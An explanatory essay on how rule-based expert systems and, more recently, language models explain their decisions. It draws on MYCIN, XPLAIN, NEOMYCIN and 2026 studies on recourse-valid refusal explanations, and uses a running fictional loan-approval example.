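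The Security Assistant, for example, recommends ways for software engineers to protect valuable data. Its rules use relations that suit a machine. The relation "prevent" links five things: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and any damage that would cancel the defence. A person thinks more simply of a defence that prevents a type of damage. The communication engineer studied a small set of an expert's explanations and drew up a second model of the subject, with simple relations that each link two things. Each relation is marked as high or low in importance, so the program can shorten an explanation by leaving out the less important ones. The model also records which relations must appear together and in what order.

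While the rules run, the system fills in this second model with the facts of the case, and the generator writes the explanation from the completed model. In one explanation, the system recommends a security measure for a site at Ramstein because the measure stops illegal logins. An illegal login could give an intruder access, which could allow the intruder to modify a data file, and that could lead to the file's substitution. The same content can also appear as a single sentence with links to further questions.

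With this method, the rule writer has no explanation work to do and the system needs no second round of reasoning. It only partly meets the fidelity requirement, because the facts in the explanation come from the actual run but the kinds of fact that can appear depend on a hand-drawn model. The rules use a relation for likely methods of attack that has no counterpart in that model. If a rule writer adds a new kind of relation and does not tell the communication engineer, the explanations will omit it without warning.

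### When rules sit inside objects

Many expert systems attach their rules to stored objects, also called frames. Suppose the lender creates a class called Loan with a property called debt limit, set at 0.40. Car loan is a kind of Loan and inherits the 0.40. Secured loan is also a kind of Loan but has its own limit of 0.50. The lender can now write a single version of R1 for all products, in which debt burden is high if payments exceed the loan's debt limit. The lender then attaches this rule to the debt-burden property.

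This shortens the rule base, but the text of R1 is no longer enough to explain a decision. An officer who reads that payments exceeded the debt limit also has to know that the limit was 0.40 and that it came from Loan. If someone changes the figure in Loan, decisions on car loans change even though R1 and Car loan look the same. The facility therefore has to record whether each value came from the user, a rule or inheritance and, if it was inherited, from which class.

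*Describe* (1986), a Bell Labs paper, makes the general point that placing rules within objects affects a system's explanations. The facility it presents, also called Describe, displayed an object-based system's structure as well as its behaviour and conclusions.

Dobbs and Saunders (1990), in *Explanation Generation in Expert Systems*, describe a similar facility, EFFESS, in more detail. They added it to a frame-based shell (an expert system without the subject knowledge) at Wright State University in Ohio. They argue that rules and frames make up for each other's weaknesses, because rules cannot define terms or describe objects and frames cannot set out how to process the knowledge they contain. Frames also sort the rules by property, which gives some idea of each rule's purpose.

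When the shell needs a value that a frame lacks, it tries to inherit one or get one through a message from another frame. If both fail, a small procedure attached to the property runs the rules for it, and some of those rules prompt the user. EFFESS's WHY answer traces this search by naming the missing property, its frame, and the part of the system that is waiting for the value. The WHAT command gives a property's current value, and WHERE gives its place in the hierarchy. In the loan example, WHERE would show that the debt limit belongs to Loan. After the run, EFFESS can list the rules that fired, or every rule it tested, marked as pending, fired or failed.

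Dobbs and Saunders gave the rules long English-like names in the programming language Ada, so that printing a rule was enough to make it readable and no text generator was needed. These names are a form of fixed text and can become outdated in the same way. Adding the facility did not require any change to the shell's data structures, and removing it means deleting fifteen lines from three routines and recompiling. Because the facility changed so little of the shell, its explanations gave a weak account of strategy. They could have included the shell's information about inheritance and the direction of chaining, but recording it would have meant altering more of the shell. Dobbs and Saunders designed the output for system builders and do not claim that it would suit ordinary users.

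*Expert system with a frame explanation system*, an IBM patent by Maier, Mueller and Saelens filed in 1992 and granted in 1995, uses frames to hold pieces of explanation rather than to represent things in the world. Experts sort the rules into classes that each serve one goal. For each class, they write a short strategy explanation of what the class does and a short reason explanation of why it makes sense. The rules stay where they are in the rule base.

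Suppose the lender puts R1 and R2 into a class called "affordability". The strategy text might be "check whether the applicant can afford the loan", and the reason text "a borrower with little money to spare may miss payments". A run would then go as follows:

1. R1 fires. It is the first rule in its class to do so, so the system creates a frame and copies in the strategy and reason texts.
2. The system adds an inference explanation derived from R1 itself: payments are 0.45 of income, so debt burden is high.
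3. R2 fires. The frame already exists, so the system adds only R2's inference explanation.
4. R3 fires. It belongs to another class, so the system creates a second frame.

A separate table records how the classes depend on one another, and the system uses it to arrange the frames in a tree, from general to detailed. The tree does not affect the order in which rules fire. Storing the same background text with every rule slows a system down when hundreds of rules fire, and this arrangement avoids that. It also makes maintenance easy, since an expert who adds a rule only has to choose its class.

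That convenience can make explanations inaccurate. Suppose the lender adds a rule to the affordability class that treats the income of anyone under 21 as insecure. The explanation will then give the class's reason, that a borrower with little money to spare may miss payments, although the new rule tests only the borrower's age. The patent does not require the expert to reread the class's explanation when adding a rule, but it would be wise to do so.

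### Wording by a language model

Large language models can produce readable text without templates or a generator. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) used them to put thousands of rules into words. A program had mined the rules from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. They argue that templates cannot cope at this scale. The names in the data are also hard to read. For example, one relation in the Freebase database is called "/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team".

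Three annotators graded the models' explanations for correctness and clarity, 100 rules at a time. Adding two worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference, but telling the model what kind of thing each variable stood for improved the explanations significantly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best of the three models tested. The annotators also counted what each explanation left out of the rule and what the model made up. A template like MYCIN's cannot make either mistake, because it prints every condition and nothing else.

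A lender could have a model write an explanation of each rule once, then have a person check the explanations before storing them. The stored text is readable, but it becomes outdated when a rule changes. The lender could instead have the model write a new explanation for each decision from the current rules. These explanations would stay current, but nobody would check them before applicants read them.

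### A true reason can be useless advice

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, November 2026) showed that a model wording each decision afresh could mislead people through its choice of which true reasons to give, even if it never made anything up. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars the family. Given the rules and the application, the model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

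Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without the person having to ask for something different. Call a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are, a "reason". Let C be the cited facts that the person could change while making the same request. If the reasons in a case are A₁, A₂ and so on, the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

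C shares at least one fact with every Aᵢ.

If one of the reasons shares no fact with C, that reason still holds however the person changes the facts in C, so the refusal stands. If C shares at least one fact with every reason, the facts outside C do not contain a complete reason. They therefore cannot force a refusal, so some change to the facts in C must lead to approval.

The applicant who pays off a card and is then declined for her missed payments is in the same position as the family. The two reasons for declining her have no fact in common, so an explanation that mentions only her debts cannot help her. Giving one reason is enough only when that reason shares a fact with every other reason.

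Arunkumar turned seven published sets of rules into small programs. Two are example policies in Cedar, a language for controlling who may do what in a software system. Two come from Gatekeeper, which accepts or rejects requests to run software on a computing cluster. The other three are the US federal rules on food assistance (SNAP), student aid and public housing. For each program, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 test cases.

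Twenty language models, ranging from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then explained the refusals. The standard prompt gave the request, the decision and the policy, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Each model answered every prompt five times. With variations on the prompt, this produced 141,750 explanations. The 11 smaller models explained all 420 cases, and the others only the 210 with several reasons. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program worked out exactly whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic method on 95 per cent of them.

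The rules themselves create the problem. In six of the seven systems, no single reason is enough in 95 to 100 per cent of possible refusals with two or more reasons. The exception is a Cedar policy modelled on GitHub, where all the reasons involve the person's role. Refusals with several reasons are also common among the possible combinations of facts, with 3,246 out of 3,428 for student aid and 2,176 out of 3,108 for food assistance. These figures weight every combination equally, so they are not rates among real applicants.

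The next table gives the average share of explanations that were recourse-valid, by the number of separate reasons.

| Separate reasons | 11 small open models, standard prompt | The same models, asked to name every rule | 4 open models with reasoning switched on | 5 frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
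| 4 or more | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

On the 210 cases with several reasons, the frontier models scored 0.92–0.99 overall and the small open models 0.23–0.70. Switching on reasoning raised the scores of four open models from 0.40–0.77 to 0.89–0.99. But the frontier models still failed on about one in six refusals with four or more reasons, where the applicant would have had to change an average of 4.5 facts to succeed.

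Checking whether the explanations were true did not reveal the problem. Arunkumar measured fidelity by whether an explanation included a reason that the rules had reported, and the models scored between 0.74 and 0.97. Fidelity predicted recourse well when there was only one reason, but with several it was no better than chance at separating explanations that could help from those that could not. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason, 37 per cent left the person facing another refusal. An explanation can therefore fully meet Moore and Paris's requirement and still lead someone to fix the wrong thing.

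Language models worked as judges only when asked whether acting on an explanation would succeed. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations one of the top two marks out of five. With the better question, GPT-6 Luna separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67, so a lender would have to test its judge before relying on it.

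Arunkumar also tried several remedies. Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking the model to name every rule behind the refusal, raised the scores of all 14 models that had scored below 0.90, by between 0.14 and 0.61. It also made the explanations longer, with 4.6 facts instead of 3.3 for the small models, and added a few more irrelevant facts. Asking the model to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference. Computing all the reasons with the rule program and putting them in the prompt worked best on the three models tested, raising the average score to 0.95. Without the policy text, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 0.97 to 0.58.

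Recourse validity is a generous measure because it counts any possible change to the cited facts, including changes the explanation does not suggest. When Arunkumar applied the changes that three models had recommended, only 17 to 21 per cent of the explanations led to approval. The study is also limited by its simplified rules and entirely synthetic cases. No people read the explanations as part of the study, so it does not show how applicants would act on them.

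Regulation B, a US credit regulation, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and according to the official guidance, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar points out that a notice that follows this advice can still leave out a reason that would get the next application refused. In computer security, a full list of reasons could help an attacker probe the policy, but for loan applicants the benefit of a full list is much greater than the risk of misuse.

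### Leaving the deduction to a rule engine

In Arunkumar's experiments, the rules made the decision and the model explained it from the policy text. In *Euclid-MCP* (Bogliolo, 2026), the model writes the rules and facts in a formal language, and Prolog, a programming language with built-in backward chaining, does the reasoning. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for language models to call outside tools.

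The model writes statements in a simple notation with IF, AND and NOT. Euclid-MCP translates them into Prolog, runs the query and returns each answer with a proof tree, which serves the same purpose as MYCIN's history tree. A diagnosis tool has three modes, which explain why a conclusion holds, why it does not, and what it would need to hold. Another tool adds or removes facts and compares the results before and after the change.

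Bogliolo's main example is a fictional company's security policy, under which an intern cannot release new code. The "why not" mode reports that interns can only read code and run tests, and that their role does not inherit from any role with permission to release. The "what needs" mode suggests a role that has the permission, such as senior developer. The comparison tool then changes the intern's role to senior developer and confirms that the query now succeeds. The loan example needed a second run like this to show whether a suggested change would work, and the models in Arunkumar's study had no such check.

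Bogliolo tested two language models working alone, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-Coder (480 billion), and Llama using Euclid-MCP. All three setups correctly answered five small logic problems with 5 to 15 facts each. On five questions about a company with 1,000 users and 1,053 facts, the models alone answered two correctly, and Llama with Euclid-MCP answered all five. Asked how many users could delete a code repository, both models alone answered 1, but the correct answer was 31. Llama took just under 1 second per question with Euclid-MCP and 7 seconds without it. Ten questions are too few to measure reliability, and both models were well short of the strongest available in late 2026. Database programs have also always been good at counting across a thousand records.

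The engine guarantees only that its conclusions follow from what the model wrote. If the model mistranslates the lender's policy and writes 0.04 for 0.40, Prolog will produce a valid proof from the wrong rule. The model can also drop a condition or a second reason when it turns the proof tree back into ordinary language. The lender can reduce both risks by keeping one checked set of rules that every program uses, as Bogliolo recommends, and by showing the proof tree beside the model's explanation.

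### Where rules depend on one another

All these methods assume that a rule makes sense by itself. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013), written in the 1980s, distinguishes two meanings of this idea. Rules are syntactically modular if a builder can add or remove one without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if each rule also keeps its meaning whatever other rules there are. The paper argues that rules about facts known with certainty usually have both properties, but that uncertain rules rarely have the second. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), also written in the 1980s, finds that MYCIN and another medical program, INTERNIST-1, simply assumed modularity in their handling of uncertainty.

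If a payslip and an employer's letter rely on the same payroll entry, the explanation facility would print a separate line for each, with its own certainty factor. Each line would match its rule, but neither would show that the total counts one fact twice, and someone who knows only one of the rules cannot spot the mistake.

Rules about certain facts can mislead as well. Suppose somebody deletes R1 by accident, and the engine treats anything it cannot prove as false, as Euclid-MCP does with NOT. R4 will then approve everyone with a clean payment record, however large their debts. Each approval will come with the accurate and sensible-looking explanation that the debt burden is not high. To find the fault, an officer would need to see that no remaining rule could conclude "high". Euclid-MCP has a tool that checks a rule base for undefined terms before a run, which should detect a deletion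 like this one but would not detect a missing fact about one applicant.

Rules can also depend on each other through shared terms. R3 refers to a "high" debt burden, which R1 defines. If the lender lowers R1's limit from 0.40 to 0.35, R3 will send more people to a senior officer, but its explanation will not change. An officer who asks HOW only once will not see the difference, so the facility should print the limit and the actual figure next to the word "high".

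The order of the rules can also carry meaning that a trace does not show, and it can affect the explanations a language model writes. In a further experiment, Arunkumar used an artificial system with eight rules for blocking requests and changed only the order in which the prompt listed them. The decisions stayed the same, but the share of Llama-3.1-8B's explanations that were recourse-valid rose from 32 per cent with the original order to 65 per cent with the order reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 71 to 87 per cent. A lender who copies its rule base into a prompt should therefore try more than one order, or compute the full list of reasons first and use the model only to word it.

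## Adding the reasons behind the rules

An explanation can match exactly what the system did without helping the reader understand why. One of MYCIN's rules excluded tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight. A physician who wondered why MYCIN would not give the drug to a six-year-old could learn at most that this rule existed and that the child was six. MYCIN had no record of the reason Clancey gives, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

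Clancey ran into such gaps while building GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. The physicians who supplied the rules had left out the intermediate steps because those steps are the same for every patient, so there was nothing for a rule to test. When the team later asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, many could not, or gave slow and tentative answers. A builder therefore can't assume that experts can readily state the reasons behind their rules.

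Experts can handle ordinary cases without the reasons behind the rules, but in unusual cases the reasons help them see when to break a rule. A physician who knows that the only objection to tetracycline is that it stains children's teeth can decide to prescribe it when the infection might kill the child. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the disease did not normally occur. Unusual winds had carried the organism from the San Joaquin Valley. A rule that required patients to have visited the valley would have failed, but a person who understood how the organism reaches people could work out what had happened.

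An explanation has no natural stopping point. The tetracycline explanation could go on to how the drug binds to bone, and from there to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests stopping at something the reader already accepts. For most rules against giving a drug, the explanation leads to some unwanted change to the body, such as nausea or diarrhoea. Few people need to be told why stained teeth are bad, so the tetracycline explanation can stop there.

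### Four kinds of reason

Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by what makes them true. The lending examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of rule | What makes it true | Clancey's example | A lending equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | The properties of a class of things | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* | A fixed monthly debit to a finance company is probably a loan repayment |
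| Cause | One thing brings about another | Steroids make certain infections more likely | Heavy debt payments make missed payments more likely |
| World fact | Common knowledge | A male patient is not pregnant | A full-time student probably has no full-time salary |
| Domain fact | A definition within the field | A poorly absorbed drug taken by mouth does not count as adequately given | A payment more than 30 days late counts as missed |

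Three of the kinds of rule can be justified by naming the definition, property or common fact behind them. Causal rules need more explanation, and the reasons for some are weak. A causal rule may rest on a well-understood mechanism, a known complication whose workings are unclear, or just a correlation. Most of MYCIN's causal rules were based on complications.

The steroids rule, Rule 543, is a causal rule with four conditions: the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence of the organism, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. Its conclusions include *E. coli* with a certainty factor of 0.4 and *Klebsiella* with 0.2. A trace prints the four conditions as equals, but the first three only establish the context, and the medical content is all in the fourth. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the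 body cause an infection.

Some conditions in a rule control which questions the system asks. MYCIN's Rule 535 links alcoholism to two organisms and requires the patient to be over 17. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks, but a student reading the printed rule could easily mistake it for evidence about the organisms.

Clancey wrote a program to explain MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It removed the conditions that established context or prevented unnecessary questions, leaving a single condition in the great majority of rules. It then linked that condition to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For Rule 535, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that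 the organism then travels in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

Clancey argues against writing these steps into the rules because nobody can observe most of them. Physicians usually make the diagnosis first and infer from it how the organism entered the body, so a system that tried to establish the entry point first would be working in the wrong direction. The reasons need to be stored separately from the rules, even though they partly repeat them.

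### A justification for R1

For the loan system, that place could be a record attached to each rule. The example below, for R1 and its limit of 0.40, is fictional, as is the rule.

| Part of the record | Entry for R1 |
|---|---|
| Cause | A borrower with heavy fixed payments has little left to absorb a cut in working hours or a large bill, and is more likely to miss payments |
| Evidence for the limit | Of the lender's past borrowers, 3 in 100 fell seriously behind when payments were just under 0.40 of income, and 7 in 100 when they were just over |
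| Who chose the limit | The credit committee, which would not accept more than 5 in 100 |
| When the reason does not hold | Very high incomes; debts that end within a few months |
| Last review | March 2026 |

The fourth entry gives the reason for R1, so a loan officer can judge when the rule fits, as the physician can by knowing about the stained teeth. The applicant earns 3,000 a month, pays 1,350 and has 1,650 left. Someone who earns 12,000 and pays 5,400 has the same ratio, 0.45, so R1 treats the two alike, but the second borrower has 6,600 left. An officer who has read the record can see that the rule's reason barely applies to the second borrower and can raise the case with a colleague.

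The record lists the cause and the limit separately because they have different grounds. The cause explains why more debt means more risk, but it doesn't determine the 0.40 limit, which depends on how many bad loans the committee will tolerate. Clancey found that MYCIN's certainty factors mixed these two kinds of grounds by combining how likely a disease was with how serious it would be to overlook it. If the lender lowers the limit to 0.35, the cause stays true, but somebody has to redo the second and third entries. The whole record is fixed text, so it can go out of date.

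### The plan hidden in the conditions

A record of this kind justifies one rule but does not explain why the system takes up one question before another. In MYCIN, the order of the rules was accidental, but the order of conditions within a rule often amounted to a plan.

MYCIN's top rule, Rule 092, is a short procedure. It gathers information about the patient's cultures and current treatment, determines whether the organisms found need treating, and then considers what other organisms the evidence suggests. Below it, the first conditions of rules like 543 make the engine determine whether the patient has meningitis, then whether it is bacterial, and only then which bacteria to cover. This is a sensible plan that moves from general to specific. It was not written anywhere in MYCIN, so WHY could not display it, and Clancey could recover it only by charting which goals led to which.

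Davis had already made some ordering explicit through meta-rules, which are rules about which rules to try first. For a pelvic abscess, Meta-Rule 002 makes the engine try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. The principle is to consider common causes first, but the meta-rule gives only the order of the two groups of organisms. Another infection would need its own meta-rule, which would also leave out the principle.

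Clancey's remedy was to rebuild MYCIN's rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, with different kinds of knowledge in separate layers. The strategy layer holds general instructions with no medical content, such as pursuing the common causes of a disorder before the unusual ones. The structure layer sorts the medical knowledge under labels that those instructions can use, and the medical rules come below it. The support for a rule, such as the effect of steroids on immunity, is a fourth kind of knowledge, but none of the systems Clancey compared represented it.

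Suppose NEOMYCIN is testing the hypothesis of bacterial meningitis. Its general instruction about unusual causes applies, so it retrieves the causes labelled "unusual": gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. A low white-cell count would be evidence for gram-negative rods. Before asking about the count, the program asks whether anything has weakened the patient's defences, as a physician would, because a "no" makes several narrower questions unnecessary. The program can now explain its strategy because the plan is stored as data that it can print.

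Clancey reports that the separation took many hours of consultation with the original rule authors to work out what their conditions were for, and he warns that the approach can turn an expert into a cataloguer of their own knowledge. The separation was also incomplete, because NEOMYCIN's instructions ran in an order that favoured alternatives at the same level over more specific ones, and the system again did not record the reason for that order.

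### Generating the program from its reasons

William Swartout approached the problem from the programmer's side. He worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes how, in 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how the program calculated a figure. Others asked why an action made sense, such as a temporary dose reduction, which the program recommended because the patient was about to have surgery, and surgery can increase sensitivity to the drug. A few were unsure about a term, such as whether "stable" included kidney function that was poor but steady.

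The program could answer only questions about its methods. Its explanations were English versions of its code, including the bookkeeping. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it reported adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. It never stated plainly that it was cutting the dose by a third. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder, because the person who wrote the recipe knew the reason but left it out.

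His system XPLAIN captured the reasons by having a program write the adviser from them and keep a record of how it did so.

1. Swartout stored a model of causes. Low potassium and high calcium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. Too much digitalis has the same effect.
2. He stored general principles of treatment. Under one of them, if a finding can cause a dangerous change that an excess of the drug also causes, the dose should be lower when the finding is present.
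3. The writing program started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It matched the principle against the model, found that both low potassium and high calcium fitted, and produced a test and a dose reduction for each.
4. It continued until every goal was an operation the computer could perform directly, and saved the whole tree of goals.

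The principle did not specify whether one dose reduction was enough when both findings were present. With digitalis, both reductions are needed, so the writing program had to arrange the two tests in sequence, with the second adjusting the dose left by the first.

When the finished adviser prompts for the potassium level and the physician types "why", the adviser looks up the step in the tree. It prints the goal above the step, the causes that matched the principle, and then what it will do if potassium is low. If the physician asks the same about calcium, the adviser gives a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium. Swartout had marked the bookkeeping steps, so the adviser leaves them out of its explanations.

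This meets the fidelity requirement in a way that an attached record like R1's cannot, because the reason produced the code. Correcting the model and rerunning the program that writes the adviser updates both the adviser and its explanations. The reason can still be wrong, since a false causal link in the model would produce both a bad test and a convincing explanation for it.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) anticipated the objection that getting a program to write the adviser is too hard. He had first meant to write the development record by hand. To make automatic writing manageable, he set aside several difficulties, including how to recover from a dead end and how to make the code efficient. He reports that the method had reproduced major portions of the original adviser. A builder in another field would need a new model and new principles but could reuse the writing program and the part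 that produced the English. The system still could not answer questions about terms.

Explainable Expert Systems, the project that followed at the University of Southern California, also addressed those questions. Its final report, Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes a demonstration program that suggests improvements to Lisp programs. In the sample dialogue, the user wants code that is easier to maintain, and the system advises replacing the command "setq" with "setf". Both store a value, but "setf" works for any storage location and "setq" only for simple variables.

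The builder of an ordinary expert system would have written one rule for this replacement, but this program derived it. Its goal was to apply changes that improve maintainability, and no stored plan matched that goal. The program's definitions describe such a change as replacing a command with one that has a more general use, so it restated the goal in those words. It then split the restated goal into one goal for each known change and found a plan for "setq to setf". It recorded every step, including the restatement.

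When the user first asks "why", the system answers that the replacement makes the program easier to maintain. When the user asks "why" again, it gives the definition and the difference between the two commands. MYCIN would have treated the second "why" as a question about the next goal up. This system treats it as a question about the statement it has just made, which is how most people would mean it. When the user asks what a generalised variable is and replies "Huh?" to the definition, the system gives examples.

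Paris notes that some programmers do not think "setf" makes code easier to maintain. The explanation is useful to them because it shows them the assumption they disagree with. But providing such explanations takes the builder a lot of work, because the knowledge has to be in a formal hierarchy of concepts that includes facts as basic as that a program has parts and an owner. Paris calls recording the complete reasoning behind a design daunting, and the project recorded only the parts that explanations needed.

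### Matching the reasons to the reader

When a system stores a long chain of causes, either the user or the program has to choose how much of it to print. MYCIN users could add a number to WHY to get a larger step in the explanation, but they seldom did. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1982) had the program choose.

One program stores medical knowledge as a network of concepts joined by rules, with each concept rated for its complexity and its importance to the explanation. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions concepts whose complexity is between the user's rating and two points above it, and raises the upper limit by two more points when the user asks for more detail. It also mentions any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's rating, and always includes the first and last concepts in the chain.

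The example is how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones.

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid gland | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | – | – | Shown |
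| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | Shown | Shown |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | – | Shown | Shown |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Shown | Shown | Shown |

The novice reads that the gland raises blood calcium, which causes stones. The more expert reader gets four intermediate steps. High blood calcium is too simple for a reader at level 6, whose range is 6 to 8, so it is included only because it is important.

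The network also lets the program explain why a certainty factor is low, which a trace can't do. For example, bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. When a user asks why, the program prints a stored passage on how bilirubin gets from the fetal blood into the fluid. It then adds that the inference is less certain because the bilirubin could also come from the mother's blood, which can enter the fluid after an injury or an earlier test of the fluid. The program finds these alternatives by looking up the other rules that lead to bilirubin.

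The system could not calculate the certainty factor itself. Doing so with Bayes' theorem would require the frequency of every possible cause and the strength of each causal link, and these figures are rarely available in medicine. Wallis and Shortliffe advise asking the expert for the certainty factor.

Each item takes little work, but the builder must supply two numbers for every concept, a complexity score for every rule, and a short passage for each rule whose workings the builder prefers not to spell out. A fixed number can also be wrong for part of the subject. Biochemical detail, for example, matters little in most hormone disorders but a great deal in diseases that affect how the body stores sugar. The prototype accepted only questions in a set format. Researchers established only later, in experiments with other systems, whether users prefer justifications to traces.

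### Reconstructing the explanation

All these systems draw their explanations from the knowledge that produced the advice, or from reasons attached to it. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) point out that a trace of detailed steps suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. Gilbert, in *Explanation and dialogue*, also found traces helpful for debugging but of limited value to most users. Wick and Thompson instead treat explaining as a problem of its own, which may require reordering the line of reasoning and adding information that the system never used.

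*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes how the prototype REX worked. The expert system produced clues about its reasoning, and a filter chose which ones to pass on. A separate program then searched its own knowledge base for an account that led from those clues to the conclusion, and another component put the account into English.

For the loan applicant, a reconstructed explanation might be: "She can probably keep up the payments while she has this job, but she is new to it and nobody has guaranteed the loan, so a senior officer should look at how secure the job is." This is easier to follow than R3 with R1 and R2 beneath it, but it starts with her ability to keep up the payments, which no rule tests.

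Wick and Thompson base their argument on how people explain things. As Lacave and Diez summarise it, a person who has solved a problem doesn't recount every step, and may bring in arguments that played no part in finding the answer. A physician writing to a colleague leaves out the tests that led nowhere, and this isn't considered dishonest. Clancey's analysis gives the argument some support, since MYCIN's reasoning didn't use the effect of steroids on immunity either. Any justification added to a rule afterwards contains something the engine did not use.

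The argument against reconstructing an explanation to lead to the conclusion is that it can hide a bad conclusion. Suppose somebody has typed 0.04 instead of 0.40 in R1. An applicant who earns 3,000 and pays 180 towards debts, with a new job and no guarantor, now goes to a senior officer. A trace shows 0.06 against a limit of 0.04, and the officer spots the mistake at once. A reconstructing program that received only "debt burden is high" would write a sensible paragraph about borrowers with too little money to spare, and the better the paragraph, the longer the mistake would go unnoticed.

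A false explanation can also help people remember a rule. Medical students learned that bacterial meningitis lowers the glucose in spinal fluid because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey reports that research had discredited this explanation but that it still helped students remember the association. A teacher might accept that, but the explanation would be a poor basis for treating a patient.

Fidelity has to come first when checking a decision, because the officer needs to find out whether the rules misfired. The same is true when a lender gives its reasons for a refusal under Regulation B. Reconstruction is better suited to readers who already have good grounds to trust the conclusion and want to understand the subject. The filter can narrow the gap between fidelity and reconstruction by always passing on the figures that each rule compared, so that the officer would see 0.06 even in the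 most fluent account. A lender could also put the trace one click behind the reconstructed version and treat any disagreement between them as a reason to inspect the rules.

Reconstruction needs a second body of knowledge that someone must keep consistent with the first. Few developers put in that much work for any of these methods. Lacave and Diez (2004) found isolated work that seldom reached real applications, and judged the explanations in most expert systems at the time to be poorer than MYCIN's.

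### Rules that a language model wrote

Language models can now write the rules as well as word the explanations, so there may be no expert to ask for the reason behind a rule. Two systems from 2026 each store something different in place of that reason.

RuleChef (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) is a program that produces rules for processing text. In the main test, the rules are search patterns that find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. A language model drafts the rules from labelled examples, and the program tests them on examples it has held back. It then shows the model the failures and asks for repairs, accepting only those that pass on the held-back examples. The finished rules run without the model.

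Each rule has a priority, a count of its matches in the held-back examples, and a precision, which is the share of those matches that were correct. A rule for case numbers had a precision of 0.86, with 22 correct matches. A rule for quantities had a precision of 1.00, from two matches. To avoid favouring rules with high precision from few matches, RuleChef ranks rules by the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of precision. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a rule that is right two times out of two scores about 0.34, and one that is right 95 times out of 100 scores about 0.89.

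On new text, the quantity rule marked case numbers such as 1432/03 as quantities. The system's F1 score for quantities, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 5.7 out of 100. A person then added one sentence of feedback saying that numbers in this form are case numbers. After one round of repairs to three rules, which took 92 seconds, the score was 35.6.

In Clancey's terms, a precision figure is the weakest sort of support for a causal rule, a correlation with no account of why it holds. That is enough for many text patterns, such as a date, which is recognisable by its format and needs little more explanation. It would not be enough for a rule like R1, because knowing how often the rule had been right would not alert an officer to the borrower with 6,600 left each month. In RuleChef's example, the person's feedback is the closest thing to a justification because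 it contains the reason the pattern was wrong. RuleChef passes accumulated feedback to the model during later repairs, but a lender using a similar method should also attach each sentence of feedback to the rule it changed.

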